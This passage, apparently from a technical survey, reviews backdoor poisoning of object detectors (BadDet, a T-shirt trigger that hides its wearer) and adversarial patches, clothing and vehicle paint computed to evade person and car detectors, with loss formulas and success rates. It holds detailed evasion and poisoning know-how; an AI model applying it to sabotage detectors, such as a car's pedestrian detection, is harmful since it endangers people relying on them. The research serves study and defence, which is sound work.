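Poisoning a detector is harder than poisoning a classifier, because each training image is labelled with a list of boxes and the trigger has to affect the right one. For *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues edited these lists in four ways. To make the detector report an object that wasn't there, they put the trigger at a random place in the image and added a box labelled "person" around it. To change one object's class, they put the trigger on the object and relabelled its box. To change every object's class, they put one trigger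 in the corner and relabelled every box. To make the detector miss a person, they put the trigger on the person and deleted the box.

The trigger was a small, half-transparent chessboard pattern added to the image files in both training and testing. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on COCO and PASCAL VOC, an older set of photographs with 20 object classes.

| Goal | Poisoning rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
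|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a person | 10% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Change one object into a person | 30% | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Change all objects into people | 30% | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Hide a person | 20% | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

Making the detector report a person who isn't there is easiest, since it only has to learn to label the chessboard as a person. To hide a person, the trigger has to override everything else in the picture that indicates a person. Chan and colleagues checked that the chessboard was not simply covering people up by testing it on untampered models, where it hid fewer than 5% of them. The attack also needs many training examples of the object to be hidden. When the researchers tried to hide sheep instead of people, the success rate fell from 67.3% to 37.2%, because far fewer training images contain sheep.

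In crowds, a trigger on one person may also lie partly inside the box of someone standing close by. Training then pushes the detector to ignore one box with the trigger in it and to report another. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) describes this conflict and adds a poisoning step to deal with it.

The success rates in *BadDet* are also less reliable than they appear, because Dunnett and colleagues found that a detector with this backdoor often reported the object under its true class as well. They and others have since built stronger versions, and researchers have tried the attack on detectors of military vehicles. *DETOUR* (2026), another backdoor attack on detectors, cites AnywhereDoor, in which a single trigger placed anywhere in the picture can cause different failures, such as mislabeling an object or missing it. Wang and colleagues cite Detector Collapse,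 which can invent, mislabel and hide objects across the whole scene with one backdoor.

### The T-shirt that hides its wearer

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, carried out the disappearance attack with a physical trigger, a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear that they bought online for about $3.50. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions of it, then drew boxes around everyone except the people in blue. This produced about 500 poisoned images, roughly 3% of the training set. They later added 50 more taken in poor light or at long distances.

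Tests of the trigger shirt used 19 phone videos, totalling about 11,800 frames, shot in rooms, in a corridor, outdoors, at the entrance to an underground car park and on a busy basketball court. People moved around at distances of up to ten metres from the camera. Those who wore the shirt had not appeared in the training images.

The shirt hid its wearer in about 98% to 99% of frames on average against the single-pass detectors YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet. The lowest rate for any video was 82.87%, for YOLOv3 in a poorly lit room. The backdoored models were about as accurate as the clean ones on standard test photographs. YOLOv3, for example, had an mAP of 86.14 with the backdoor and 86.19 without it.

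Ma and colleagues counted a person as hidden if no box overlapped the person by at least half, so these figures would count a box around the head alone as a success for the attacker. The shirt also worked only while the bear was visible. In one video three people walked away from the camera, and the detectors found all of them. Ma and colleagues left that video out of the averages because the trigger was not in view. They write that the detectors also found the wearer in other videos when he turned his back, yet some of these videos have success rates of 100%, so the rates seem to leave out those frames. If so, the detectors found the wearer more often over the whole video than the rates suggest.

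With poisoned images alone, the shirt hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN in only 14.26% of frames on average, and most of that came from two videos at the car park, where the rates were above 80%. Ma and colleagues attribute the low rate to how Faster R-CNN learns to propose regions. An unlabelled person counts as background, but training uses only a random sample of the background, so the network seldom learns from the person in the blue shirt. When they changed the training process so that the network had to treat the wearer as background, the average rose to 94%, but an attacker who can only contribute images cannot make that change.

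*BadDet* reported some success against Faster R-CNN with poisoned data alone, including an 80.0% success rate for hiding people on COCO. The tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why. For instance, *BadDet* poisoned a much larger share of the images and used a pattern added by software instead of a shirt on a moving person.

### Distance, light and hidden triggers

The attack in *Dangerous Cloak* depended heavily on filming conditions, and Ma and colleagues improved it by adding 50 images filmed in conditions where it had failed. Without these images, the shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 85.88% of frames on average, and in only 58.17% of frames in one of the basketball court videos. With them, the average rose to 97.88% and the basketball video reached 100%.

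Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, tried to build these conditions into the training. They criticise earlier attacks for adding a trigger of the same pixel size to every image. A shirt pattern that covers one sixth of a person's height is 60 pixels high when the person is 360 pixels tall in the frame, but 10 pixels high when the person is farther away and only 60 pixels tall. A detector trained only on a 30-pixel pattern has learned a trigger that matches the real shirt at just one distance. Qian and colleagues therefore scale the trigger to the box round each object, so that small, distant people carry a small trigger.

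To help their backdoor withstand changes in light and rain, Qian and colleagues attack it during training. They search for the disturbance to the trigger that best restores the correct answer, add it to the poisoned image, and train the detector to give the attacker's answer anyway. The evasion attacks of 2014 used a similar search, but to fool a finished model rather than to strengthen a backdoor. Qian and colleagues report that their changes made the attack more robust in image files, in simulated scenes and in the real world.

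A trigger that works in any light and at any distance is also easier for people to notice. Chen and colleagues argued for hiding it because reviewers are less likely to remove poisoned images if they can't see the pattern, and other people can't use the backdoor if they don't know what sets it off. In one version of their attack, the glasses in the training images were so faint that people would hardly notice them, but the attacker wore them in full view. This worked with 57 images for purple sunglasses but took about ten times as many for thin black frames, which cover less of the face.

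The 2025 face-recognition experiment also used triggers partly blended into the training photographs. In a version with two triggers, the attack worked 99.95% of the time when both were in the picture. If a backdoor needs two objects at once, a tester who tries either one alone will not find it, and a passer-by is less likely to set it off.

A trigger in the scene can't be faint, because the camera loses faint patterns. The attacker can instead use an object that doesn't draw attention, or keep the trigger out of sight until needed. Ma and colleagues also tried a hat but used the T-shirt for their main tests, because guards may ask people to take off a hat but rarely a shirt. The bear on the shirt's chest had no effect while the wearer walked away from the camera. By contrast, *DETOUR* classes *BadDet* and its 2026 successor *BadDet+* as attacks that rely on a patch, which somebody would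 have to attach to the object.

Hiding the false labels is harder with detectors. A reviewer may dismiss one missing box around a person in a blue T-shirt as a careless mistake, but may notice a pattern if 500 people in the same shirt have no box. Ma and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an attacker might poison a detector while leaving all the boxes correct, but left this for later work. In 2023 Qian and colleagues cited a clean-label attack on detectors that was designed to pass manual inspection of the images.

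### What a backdoor costs the attacker

The number of poisoned images an attacker needs varies widely. Chen and colleagues used 57 among about 600,000, Ma and colleagues used about 3% of the training set, and *BadDet* used between 10% and 30%. Wenger and colleagues found that attacks using worn objects needed 15% to 25%, but their training set covered only ten people, so that range may not hold for larger systems. Someone on the data team could add 57 images unnoticed, but poisoning a quarter of a large data set practically requires control of the whole collection. For some detectors, the attacker must also control the training.

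The backdoor also has to keep working after the owner changes the model. To simulate a developer who adapts a downloaded model, Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their American traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy on signs with the trigger was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network that started from an American model without the backdoor. The attacker could lower accuracy further by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger before releasing the model. At one level of amplification, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

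Whether a backdoor in an object detector survives retraining on clean images depends on the attacker's goal. Chan and colleagues poisoned models on COCO and then retrained them on clean VOC images. The trigger still made the models detect a nonexistent person in 92.1% to 93.8% of cases and miss a real one in 50.9% to 63.0%. It made them misclassify one object as a person in only about 18% of cases, and all objects in about 14%. They attribute these low rates to differences between the two data sets. In VOC, for example, the class "tv" includes computer monitors, and the trigger caused only 5% of these objects to be classified as people, compared with 38% of cars. Their claim that retraining on clean images cannot remove the backdoor therefore holds for making people appear or disappear, but hardly for changing an object's class.

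The T-shirt backdoor still worked, but less often, after Ma and colleagues retrained CenterNet to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. Its average success rate fell from 98.95% to 78.54%, and in one outdoor video it was only 52.56%. They expect longer retraining to weaken it further. Starting from a clean model also helps the owner a little. When Chen and colleagues poisoned only the last stage of a face-recognition model's training, the purple-sunglasses backdoor needed 230 poisoned images to pass a 90% success rate, about four times as many as before.

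An ordinary object that looks like the trigger can reveal a backdoor by setting it off. In tests by Chen and colleagues, other glasses never set off the backdoor. Ma and colleagues dressed people in the same T-shirt in four other colours, two of which had not appeared in training, and the detector found all of them. These results show that a backdoor can be quite specific, but the near copies tested are only a small part of what a street camera films. If a camera films 10,000 people a day and one in a thousand wears something close enough to the trigger, ten people will be missing from its records each day, and an operator may look into the cause.

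Some attackers would want a common trigger. For example, Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who plants a backdoor in a self-driving car's detector so that it ignores everyone wearing a certain company's uniform.

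## Clothing and patches that hide people, 2019 to 2026

The T-shirt with the cartoon bear hid its wearers only from detectors that Ma and colleagues had trained to miss them. To hide from a detector that no one has tampered with, a person needs a pattern computed to fool that detector or a similar one. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented an early example, a printed card about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body.

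People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in clothing, build and pose, and a pattern has no fixed place on them. Thys and colleagues therefore used many real photographs of pedestrians. They ran the YOLOv2 detector on each photograph, pasted the current version of the patch at the centre of every person it found, and ran the detector again. At each step they randomly varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and noise, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for the turtle. They then used the gradient to adjust the patch.

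### Hidden, printable and smooth

The quantity they minimised has three terms:

L = L_obj + α × L_nps + β × L_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, since a single surviving box is enough to reveal the person.

L_nps keeps the colours printable. For every pixel p in the patch, it adds the distance to the nearest colour c that the printer can produce:

L_nps = Σₚ min_c |p − c|

If a printer can produce only greys of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.6 adds 0.1 to the sum, and a pixel of 0.5 adds nothing.

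L_tv keeps the image smooth by comparing each pixel with the one below it and the one beside it:

L_tv = Σ √((pᵢⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A pixel that differs from two of its neighbours by 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5 to the smoothness penalty. Without this penalty, the patch could rely on fine detail that a camera a few metres away would average out. The weights α and β, which Thys and colleagues set by experiment, control the trade-off between how well the patch hides a person and how well its pattern survives printing and filming.

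At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 detected 26.46% of people with the patch in the picture, compared with 87.14% with a patch of random noise. A patch designed to lower only the score for the class "person" worked much worse, leaving 77.58% detected. When Thys and colleagues lowered the product of the two scores, one patch resembled a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector without a teddy bear class.

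All these figures come from patches pasted into image files. The only evidence for the printed card is video footage, in which it seems to work well if the person holds it in the right position. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### Why cloth is harder than card

A card stays flat. A shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves, so parts of the pattern shrink, tilt or disappear into folds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured these movements by filming people in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame, and the distance each corner moved between two frames showed how the cloth had deformed. For points between the corners, they used a formula called a thin plate spline. It gives the displacement of a point p with coordinates φ and ψ, calculated separately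 for the horizontal and vertical directions:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift, stretch and skew the whole shirt, and the sum adds a local bend for each checkerboard corner p̂ᵢ. Xu and colleagues applied such deformations to the candidate pattern during the search so that the finished pattern would still work on wrinkled cloth. They also printed 960 colour samples to learn how printing changed each colour.

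The table shows how often each pattern hid its wearer, first with the pattern added to videos by software and then with real printed shirts.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without folds | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with folds | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

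In the digital test, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found the other person, who wore ordinary clothes. However, the detection threshold was 0.7, so a wearer detected with 0.65 confidence still counted as hidden.

The shirt worked best within 20 degrees of head-on and up to four metres from the camera. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond seven metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Sitting down reduced success to 32% because it covered part of the shirt. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also modelled wrinkles and viewing angle, reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people in motion.

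### Transfer on screen and in print

In the digital tests by Xu and colleagues, a shirt made for one detector hid its wearer from the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* found much better transfer, at least for patches pasted into photographs. Here are the average precision scores for people, where a lower score means a stronger attack:

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
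|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The patch made using YOLOv2 reduced Faster R-CNN's performance slightly more than the patch made using Faster R-CNN itself. The grey patch accounts for a large part of the drop in some columns, but the computed patches cause a much larger drop than the grey patch does.

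The patterns lost most of this transfer when printed. The researchers photographed people holding posters at 15 places and a person wearing printed shirts at ten. The posters barely affected the same version of Faster R-CNN. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and did not transfer well to other detectors. To find out why, the researchers made paper dolls from printed photographs of people, dressed them in paper patches and photographed them. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on posters, even though the dolls don't wrinkle or move. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to pixelation, compression and other processing by the camera.

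Modelling folds in the fabric raised the success rate by 20 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' filmed tests against YOLOv2, but made the patterns in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* less effective. That paper attributes the decline to a harder search for effective patterns. The results may also differ because Xu and colleagues took their deformations from a real moving shirt, whereas the other team used random crumpling.

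### Patterns that work from every side

A single patch on the chest can't be seen from behind. Covering the whole shirt with copies only partly solves this, because a camera to one side may see the right half of one copy and the left half of the next, and the patch was not designed to work in pieces. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. In their digital test, the patch by Thys and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 1.000 to 0.352 when the whole patch was visible, but random pieces of a tiled version reduced it only to 0.827.

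Hu and colleagues instead looked for a texture any piece of which would fool a person detector. They first trained a network to generate textures of any size by applying the same operations at every position. They then searched for the best small input to repeat across the cloth, cropping pieces at random and treating the input's opposite edges as joined. Because a crop could straddle a join, the search had to make the texture effective there too. Random pieces of the result reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 0.362, nearly as low as the complete patch had.

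A tailor made clothes from the printed cloth, and three people wore them while turning slowly in front of a camera two metres away. The success rate, averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt. A texture of random colours reached 9%. The computed texture succeeded nearly every time from the front and back, but less often from the side, where the camera saw less cloth, and from farther away. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a later alternative, AdvCaT (2023), which designs the texture on 3D models of clothes.

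### Clothing for thermal cameras

Printed colours don't help against a thermal camera, which records how warm a surface is. Insulating the whole body doesn't solve the problem either, because a person still gives off heat by breathing. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* that fully insulated clothing lowered a detector's average precision by only 22.8%.

Their alternative was a shirt partly covered with small blocks of aerogel, a very good insulator. The blocks form a pattern like a QR code, in which insulated squares look dark to the camera and bare ones look bright. Each square is either insulated or not, so the search can't change it in small steps. Zhu and colleagues gave each square a probability of being insulated, adjusted these probabilities by gradient, and rounded the result to yes or no. They minimised

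L = L_obj + λ × L_black

where L_black is the average probability of insulation. This term saves material and lets the wearer's skin breathe. It cost little: with λ at 0.1, the share of insulated squares fell from 52.0% to 47.3%, and the digital attack weakened by only 1.5 percentage points.

Five volunteers turned on the spot at three, five and seven metres from a thermal camera, wearing each kind of clothing in turn. The computed pattern lowered the average precision of YOLOv3, which Zhu and colleagues had retrained on thermal images, by 64.6%. A random pattern of squares lowered it by 28.3% and ordinary clothes by 4.0%. Any pattern of warm and cold squares helps hide the wearer by breaking up the body's outline, but more than half of the computed pattern's effect depends on how its squares are arranged. As with printed shirts, the clothing worked least well from the side, and its success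 dropped quickly beyond seven metres.

The pattern transferred poorly to other detectors. Zhu and colleagues then made a second shirt using four detectors at once and tested it on three others. It lowered average precision by 40.4% and 51.9% on two of them, but by only 16.2% on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) proposes building 3D thermal models of the body and clothing from real infrared photographs and simulating how the clothes look at different times and places.

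### VFACamou and the view from a drone

Most of these patterns are loud enough to attract attention from people. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, try to hide people from drones with clothing that also blends into its surroundings. An image generator produces a texture from a prompt such as "trunk", and software wraps it round a moving 3D model of a person. A separate model estimates the light in the background photograph, so that the software can light the clothed figure to match. The search then minimises

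L = L_det + λ × L_nat

L_det measures how much the true box overlaps with the best-fitting "person" box whose confidence is above the threshold, whereas earlier attacks lowered the detector's confidence. It falls to zero when no such box overlaps the true box, because the detector reports either nothing there or something else. One part of L_nat pulls each colour towards the nearest in a set of military colours, such as jungle green or desert yellow, and the other keeps local contrast near a chosen level.

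Yan and colleagues computed one texture using Faster R-CNN and another using YOLOv8, then tested both digitally on eight detectors. The table compares these textures with UV-Attack, the strongest overall of the four earlier methods they tested. A person counted as hidden if no "person" box with confidence above 0.5 overlapped the true box by at least 0.1.

| Detector tested | VFACamou, made on Faster R-CNN | UV-Attack, made on Faster R-CNN | VFACamou, made on YOLOv8 | UV-Attack, made on YOLOv8 |
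|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.02% | 43.28% | 53.74% | 52.00% |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.60% | 52.42% | 78.72% | 72.02% |
| RetinaNet | 89.72% | 45.94% | 57.96% | 62.14% |
| SSD | 78.40% | 48.66% | 57.14% | 60.86% |
| FCOS | 95.60% | 62.18% | 68.46% | 70.06% |
| YOLOv3 | 40.32% | 11.86% | 24.56% | 35.88% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.10% | 36.96% | 66.86% | 58.36% |
| YOLOv9 | 56.34% | 5.08% | 13.64% | 21.90% |

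Yan and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperforms all the others holds for the texture made on Faster R-CNN, but UV-Attack did better on five of the eight detectors when both methods used YOLOv8. The comparison also has no plain clothing as a control, though the weakest attacks give a rough idea of how often each detector would miss people wearing it. One of these attacks hid people from YOLOv9 only 0.08% of the time, so that detector hardly ever misses a person in ineffective clothing. SSD missed at least 24.78% of people under every attack and may well miss many even without one.

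The same experiments cast doubt on Hu and colleagues' report that their repeating texture hid people from Faster R-CNN 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if a box overlapped the true one by more than half. When Yan and colleagues retested the method on the same detector, it succeeded 62.20% of the time at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but only 8.12% of the time when almost any touching box counted as a detection. In most cases, the detector still drew a box on part of the person. VFACamou succeeded about 93% of the time under both rules.

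The simulated drone flies low or far away, so its camera views the person from only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. A drone at a height of 50 metres reaches 18 degrees when it is about 150 metres away along the ground, and any closer it looks down more steeply than in any of the training views. The person's size in the image varied by a factor of 1.5. Without this variation, success on Faster R-CNN fell to 58.96%.

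Yan and colleagues tested the texture made on Faster R-CNN physically by printing it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers. A drone filmed one person wearing them outdoors in different poses and at different distances. They ran five of the eight detectors on the video: Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, SSD, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. They chart the success rates across confidence thresholds but don't describe filming the same person from the drone in ordinary clothes. The test supports the claim that the pattern still works when printed, but with one outfit, one wearer and no control, it can't show how well the clothes would work in general.

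Yan and colleagues also set out to deceive human observers. They measured colour similarity between the texture and its surroundings, which was 75.32% with the naturalness term and 64.22% without it, but they didn't ask anyone to look for the person in the pictures. A person can match the colour of a wood and still stand out by shape, shadow or movement.

### Patterns against street cameras in 2026

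In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, an American cybersecurity specialist, demonstrated his noRecognition project at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. He wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a live camera made by Flock, a company whose cameras read licence plates for American police. According to Bitdefender, a security company, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen's system had tested 31 million patterns against detection software, adjusting them whenever the software detected one. He said the car's wheels were a challenge.

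This was an uncontrolled demonstration on a car, with no baseline, and these cameras make mistakes even without an attack. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time.

Swearingen also sells a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, with a different pattern for each buyer. The Yaris test is weak evidence about the clothing, because fabric folds, unlike a car's panels. He claims that his patterns beat 11 surveillance algorithms, which Jalopnik describes as open source without naming them. But according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), the 11 include models extracted from cameras in use. If that is right, the claim is stronger evidence about commercial cameras. Fast Company Middle East reports that he keeps the strongest patterns offline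 so that camera operators can't train on them, which also makes those patterns harder for anyone else to test.

The artist Simon Weckert designed a patterned shirt in response to a trial of AI video surveillance at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. *Digital Camouflage* (Weckert, 2026) describes the Berlin software as a scanner that sorts behaviour into normal and suspicious. Weckert developed the pattern against the YOLO detector by repeatedly testing it on a person, measuring the confidence score and adjusting the pattern. The results for VFACamou show that a pattern that works on one version of YOLO may fail on another.

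In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter held the shirt in front of a camera, and the green box labelled "PERSON" disappeared until he moved the shirt away. Because he was holding the shirt, the test resembles the 2019 card more than clothing on a moving body, and part of the effect may come from the shirt covering him. According to Laughing Squid, Weckert emphasises that the shirt is an art project.

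### Hiding a body and changing a name

Swearingen's claims also cover devices that run Clearview AI, a face-recognition service. Hiding a body from a detector is a different task from making a face recogniser miss a match or name the wrong person, as the printed eyeglass frames of 2016 did. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed patterns against face recognition in *Adversarial Camouflage* that are meant to be easy for users to reproduce.

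A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector also prevents face recognition if the system searches for faces only inside the detector's boxes. A system that searches the whole image can still find the wearer's face, because the shirt doesn't cover it.

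## Painted patterns that hide vehicles, 2019 to 2026

A patch on a car door, like one on the chest of a shirt, can't be seen from the other side. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) identify this in *ACTIVE* as the main weakness of patches on vehicles. Adversarial camouflage avoids the problem by covering the whole painted surface with a computed pattern.

In *DTA*, an earlier paper by the same group, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) put several patterns on a simulated Audi TT and measured how well Faster R-CNN detected it. With ordinary paint, the average precision (AP) was 94 out of 100. Two designs that covered only parts of the car lowered it to 82 and 89. A mosaic of random colours over all the paintwork lowered it to 69, and a computed mosaic lowered it to 41. The partial designs and the computed mosaic were aimed at different detectors, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests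 that coverage matters a lot.

### Paint, render, score, repaint

The attacker starts with a 3D model of the vehicle, which has a mesh for the shape and a flat image, the texture, for the paint. A map links every point on the mesh to a point in the texture, much as a sewing pattern links flat cloth to a finished coat. The search then repeats five steps:

1. Wrap the current texture round the mesh.
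2. Pick a camera position at random and render the vehicle from there.
3. Paste the rendered vehicle onto a background.
4. Run the detector and read its score for the vehicle.
5. Work out how each point of the texture affected the score, and change the paint so that the score falls.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, set the loop out in equations that amount to

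minimise over T: E [ L( S × R(T, φ) + (1 − S) × B ) ], with the camera position φ drawn at random

R(T, φ) is the vehicle rendered with texture T, and B is the background. The mask S is 1 where the vehicle is and 0 elsewhere. L is low when the detector fails to find the vehicle. Averaging over camera positions is expectation over transformation, the method used to make the turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle.

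The fifth step needs two slopes. Suppose a door panel lies in shade, so raising the red of one texture point by 0.10 raises the red of the matching image pixel by only 0.06, a slope of 0.6. Suppose the detector's score falls by 0.02 for each unit of red in that pixel, a slope of −0.02. Multiplying the two slopes gives −0.012, so the search should add red to that texture point. The second slope comes from the detector in the usual way. The first has to come from the renderer, and an ordinary game engine doesn't calculate it.

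### Searching without the renderer's gradient

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, worked around this by training another neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this substitute takes a pattern, a background and a vehicle, and predicts the detector's score. Because the attacker can calculate gradients through the substitute, the method can search for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. It then tries that pattern in the real simulator, adds the result to the substitute's training data, and repeats. In one rendered scene, the detector classified the painted car as a cake.

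*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) searched directly, without a substitute, among small patterns that the software enlarged and repeated across the car. It used CARLA, an open driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, as does most later work on vehicles.

Suryanto and colleagues reran both methods when they tested their own, DTA, which does use gradients. They computed the DTA pattern separately for each detector. The table gives the AP for a simulated Toyota Camry seen from 5 to 15 metres away.

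| Paint | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 99 |
| Random mosaic | 62 | 89 |
| CAMOU | 53 | 81 |
| Direct search (2020) | 46 | 77 |
| DTA | 34 | 76 |

Random colours account for more than half of DTA's effect on EfficientDet-D0. Against YOLOv4, gradients gained one point over the direct search.

### What DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA fixed

By 2021, some researchers were using neural renderers, which supply gradients. These renderers drew only the vehicle and pasted it onto a finished background, so the windscreen was opaque and the car cast no proper shadow. A pattern could exploit features of this crude rendering. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto and colleagues show an earlier full-coverage pattern that hid a car in images from the renderer used to design it. When they moved the pattern to Unreal Engine, the detector found the car as usual.

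DTA trains a neural network to imitate the game engine's rendering. Suryanto and colleagues rendered a car in 50 flat colours at 75 locations and from eight directions, changing only the colour within each scene, and the network learned to predict how the picture changes with the colour. If white paint (1.0) appears as 0.6 at some pixel and black paint (0.0) appears as 0.1, then paint of value v should appear there as roughly 0.1 + 0.5v. The 0.1 might be a reflection from the sky, and the 0.5 is the slope that the search needs. The network learns this relation for every pixel, so the search can take shadows and reflections into account.

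DTA projected a small repeated pattern onto the car as if the car were nearly flat, which distorted the pattern on curved parts. It also used only one car model when searching for the pattern. ACTIVE projected the pattern from three directions and blended the results according to which way each part of the surface faced. This required no vehicle-specific texture map, so Suryanto and colleagues could compute one pattern on five cars at once and test it on five others.

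ACTIVE also changed what the search minimises. Many earlier attacks lowered only the score for "car", which can leave the detector drawing the same box but labelling it "truck". ACTIVE takes the boxes that overlap the vehicle by more than half, finds the highest product s of objectness and class score over all classes, and minimises −log(1 − s). Suppose a pattern cuts this product to 0.1 for "car" but raises it to 0.7 for "truck". Counting only "car" gives a loss of 0.11, which leaves little to reduce. Counting all classes gives 1.20, so the search continues. A further term favours paint close to the main colours of the background. It has the same form as the printability term that Thys and colleagues used for their card, with background colours in place of printable ones.

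*RAUCA* (2024) next improved the patterns by varying the weather in its simulated training images and using a renderer that could reproduce the effects on the paint. *CNCA* (2024) similarly paired a standard differentiable renderer with a network that adds the scene's light to the car. Liang and colleagues later compared camouflage patterns at noon, at sunset, at night, in fog and in rain. Across these conditions, YOLOv3's AP averaged 89.6 for ordinary paint, 63.1 for DTA, 40.2 for ACTIVE and 22.2 for RAUCA.

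### When views pull the paint in different directions

Liang and colleagues then studied the fifth step of the loop. A car covers fewer pixels from 15 metres than from 5, so a distant view samples only scattered points of the texture and leaves the points between them unchanged. Their fix, gradient calibration, copies each sampled point's gradient to unsampled neighbours within a set radius.

Hiding a car from different viewpoints can also require opposite changes to the same paint. Suppose two numbers describe the paint, and the gradient gives a change of (2, 0) for the view in which the car is currently detected most strongly and (−1, 1) for another view. The plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which loses much of the change needed for the first view. Liang and colleagues rank the views by loss and remove from each view's gradient any part that lies along the gradients ranked above it. The second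 change becomes (0, 1), and the average becomes (1, 0.5).

YOLOv3's AP for a simulated Audi was 90.17 with ordinary paint and 11.75 with a pattern that used neither change. Calibration alone lowered it to 3.45, removing the conflicts alone to 8.63, and both together to 2.16. AP was zero at viewing angles of 15 degrees and above, but still 12.53 from ground level. The pattern did not cover the tyres, which can help a detector recognise a car.

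### Relightable scenes

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, replaced the simulated car with a reconstruction from photographs. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until rendered views match the photographs. In the standard form, a blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction. This suits a shiny car, but it lets the search for camouflage give one spot different colours for different cameras, which paint can't do. They therefore store the base colour separately from the light falling on it. The search changes only the base colour, while the software varies the light and generates a matching background.

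They also found that the failures of three earlier methods cluster at the same viewing angles, whatever the pattern, and attribute this to the vehicle's shape and its unpainted parts. Averaging over all views lets a search neglect such angles. R-PGA keeps a running difficulty score sᵢ for each combination of angle, distance and light, and picks combination i for the next round with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

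where τ controls how strongly the search favours hard cases. With τ at 1 and only two combinations, scored 2 and 0, the search picks the harder one 88% of the time.

Both papers computed their patterns on YOLOv3 and tested them on other detectors in simulation. The table gives AP for ordinary paint and for the computed pattern.

| Detector | Gradient calibration: ordinary | Computed | R-PGA: ordinary | Computed |
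|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (known) | 90.2 | 2.2 | 52.5 | 2.3 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 22.7 | 74.0 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 14.6 | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 28.1 | 62.7 | 5.7 |
| DETR / Deformable DETR | 97.6 | 6.3 | 58.8 | 2.1 |
| PVT | 90.4 | 28.3 | 73.1 | 25.2 |
| DINO | not tested | not tested | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| GLIP | not tested | not tested | 93.9 | 67.5 |

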